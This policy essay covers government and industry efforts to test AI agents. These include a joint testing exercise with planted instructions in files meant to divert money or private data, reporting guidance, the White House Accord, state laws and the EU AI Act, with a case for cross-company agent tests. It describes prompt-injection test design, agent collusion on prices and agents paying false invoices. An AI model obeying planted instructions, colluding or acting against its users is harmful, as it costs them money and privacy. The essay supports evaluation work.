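A network of government institutes has begun working out how to test agents consistently. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes work by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. The US, home to most of the leading developers, is not among them. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests of hacking.

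In the fraud and leakage tests, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a file reader or an email program. Some tasks were plainly harmful. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send someone's money or private data elsewhere. A third kind left out necessary information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message. Seah and colleagues list 79 fraud tasks and 79 leakage tasks. If both tested models attempted every task in all nine languages, there were 2,844 runs.

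Two further models judged the results, and people checked them. The main scores were:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passes ÷ all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which people and the judging model disagreed ÷ tasks that people could assess

Seah and colleagues treat the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test agents, and they identify the models only as A, B, C and D. They found so few public tests for agents that they had to rewrite questions meant for chatbots, turning "how can I do this" into "do this for me". Some existing tests use a language model to imitate the agent's tools, but its responses vary from run to run, so the institutes wrote fixed tools by hand.

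That choice makes results easier to compare, but it removes the interaction between agents that a joint test has to measure. In the fraud and leakage tests, each agent worked alone, and everything it encountered gave prepared responses. A real counterparty agent is as variable as the imitation tools that the institutes rejected, and a joint test would have to accept that variability.

Even so, the institutes could adapt much of the design. They could replace the file containing a planted instruction with another company's agent and give that agent an incentive to obtain the money. They would also need to score the pair's combined outcome, because in the washing machine sale both agents would get a perfect pass rate, and only a score for the whole sale would show that something went wrong.

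The network has also published advice on reporting results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, similar questions would give scores between about 74 and 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 per cent isn't necessarily better. The difference is clearer in some of the earlier examples. If customers get machines they never ordered in 30 of 300 runs with B's shop agent and in 6 of 300 with A's own, the intervals are roughly 7 to 14 per cent and 1 to 4 per cent, which do not overlap.

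ISED distinguishes three audiences for a result. The public should get enough to understand it, trusted bodies such as other institutes can receive more sensitive details, and the developer may need a full account of each weakness to repair it. A joint test adds a fourth audience, the competitor whose agent was in the same run. Company B may need to know that company A's agent treats "authorised" as mere approval to fix its own half of the problem, but it doesn't need to know that A's agent also pays false invoices. The network would have to write rules for what competitors are told.

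ISED also thinks impartial bodies, including the network's members, are well suited to keeping some test questions permanently private. This would help joint tests too. Nine institutes could each write a few scenarios and use them in turn, so no developer would see the whole collection in one round.

### Whether anyone has to take part

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord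 morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should aim to have met by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no stated penalties for missing a deadline.

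The accord calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. That would cover an agent that broke into a rival's shop, but not two agents dealing with each other by permitted means. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add joint tests to the agenda. If Google and OpenAI hired the same one of the new auditors, they could each authorise it to connect their agents, and neither would have to deal directly with the other.

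Faisal reports that the government's AI task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum could therefore be a natural place to arrange such tests. However, Nvidia and SpaceX are not among its six established members, and Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign the accord.

American states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also become the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in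 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws regulate one developer at a time and mainly address catastrophes, which in California means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A mistaken delivery falls far below that threshold. With little effort, a state could extend its law to require each published framework to explain how the developer tests its agents with other companies' agents. Some developers might answer that they don't, but their customers would then know that the agents hadn't been tested this way.

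The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering interaction. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce risks that could affect Europe as a whole, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Act's examples of such risks include the effects of interaction, and its accompanying code of practice lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider. But a developer could probably satisfy the code by testing copies of its own model together. Serious incidents, as Thurnherr and colleagues summarise the definition, include deaths, serious harm to health, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition covers indirect causes, so an accident between two companies' agents could qualify if the harm were this severe.

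Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the US and China did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

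| Measure | Can a developer refuse? | Outside testing or audit | Does it reach interaction between companies' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Yes | Government review for up to 30 days | Not according to press accounts of its contents |
| White House Accord | Yes | An auditor for each company, with no date for finishing | Only if an agent breaks into another company's systems |
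| EU AI Act | No, if it offers the model in the EU | The Commission can evaluate a model | Partly, as a risk to consider |
| California's SB 53 | No | None required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None required | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| Paris Call | Yes | "Where appropriate" | Possibly, through alerts about serious incidents |

A law requiring joint tests would solve the problem of trust, because no developer would have to guess whether its rivals would join. It would also avoid much of the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

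Governments' power to compel participation matters most for tests of whether agents collude. A developer whose customers profit from high prices may prefer to stay out of these tests even if it is sure that every rival will join, so somebody has to pay it or require it to take part.

Such a law should require participation but leave the scenarios to the host, because a statute that listed them would be out of date within months. It should start with the largest developers and the pairs of agents that interact most often. To prevent token compliance, the law could make it an offence to enter one agent in the tests while preparing to sell another.

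Governments could also require tests as customers, without a new law. A tax office buying an agent to deal with accountants' agents could require the supplier to test the two kinds together first. This would apply only to suppliers that want the contract, but for the largest government contracts, they are likely to include most of the leading developers.

### Developers in other countries

No government can compel every developer whose agents its citizens will encounter. An Australian shop may use an agent built in California, and Australian officials have no obvious way to demand access to it before release. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could run critical tests for other institutes. Australia could send its scenarios to the American or British institute and receive the results, though it would depend on that institute's goodwill and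 its agreements with developers.

Chinese developers are the hardest to include. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign the White House Accord, and China did not take part in the network's agent tests. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to hand unreleased agents to each other's governments, particularly while American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models. Leaving Chinese agents out would weaken the results, since the firms run by DeepSeek in Lee's pricing experiment behaved very differently alongside Gemini.

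Part of this gap is easy to close because many leading Chinese models are open. Anyone can download one on the day of its release and test it with other companies' agents without asking permission. The American framework excludes open models, so officials who rely on it alone will miss them. An institute with a mock market ready could have results within days.

The EU has some leverage over developers of closed Chinese agents, because its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. A host in a third country might also be acceptable to both sides. Singapore's institute, which led the fraud and leakage tests, is a plausible candidate. If neither option works, governments can publish reference agents that a Chinese company could test against at home, although nobody outside the company could confirm that it had run the tests.
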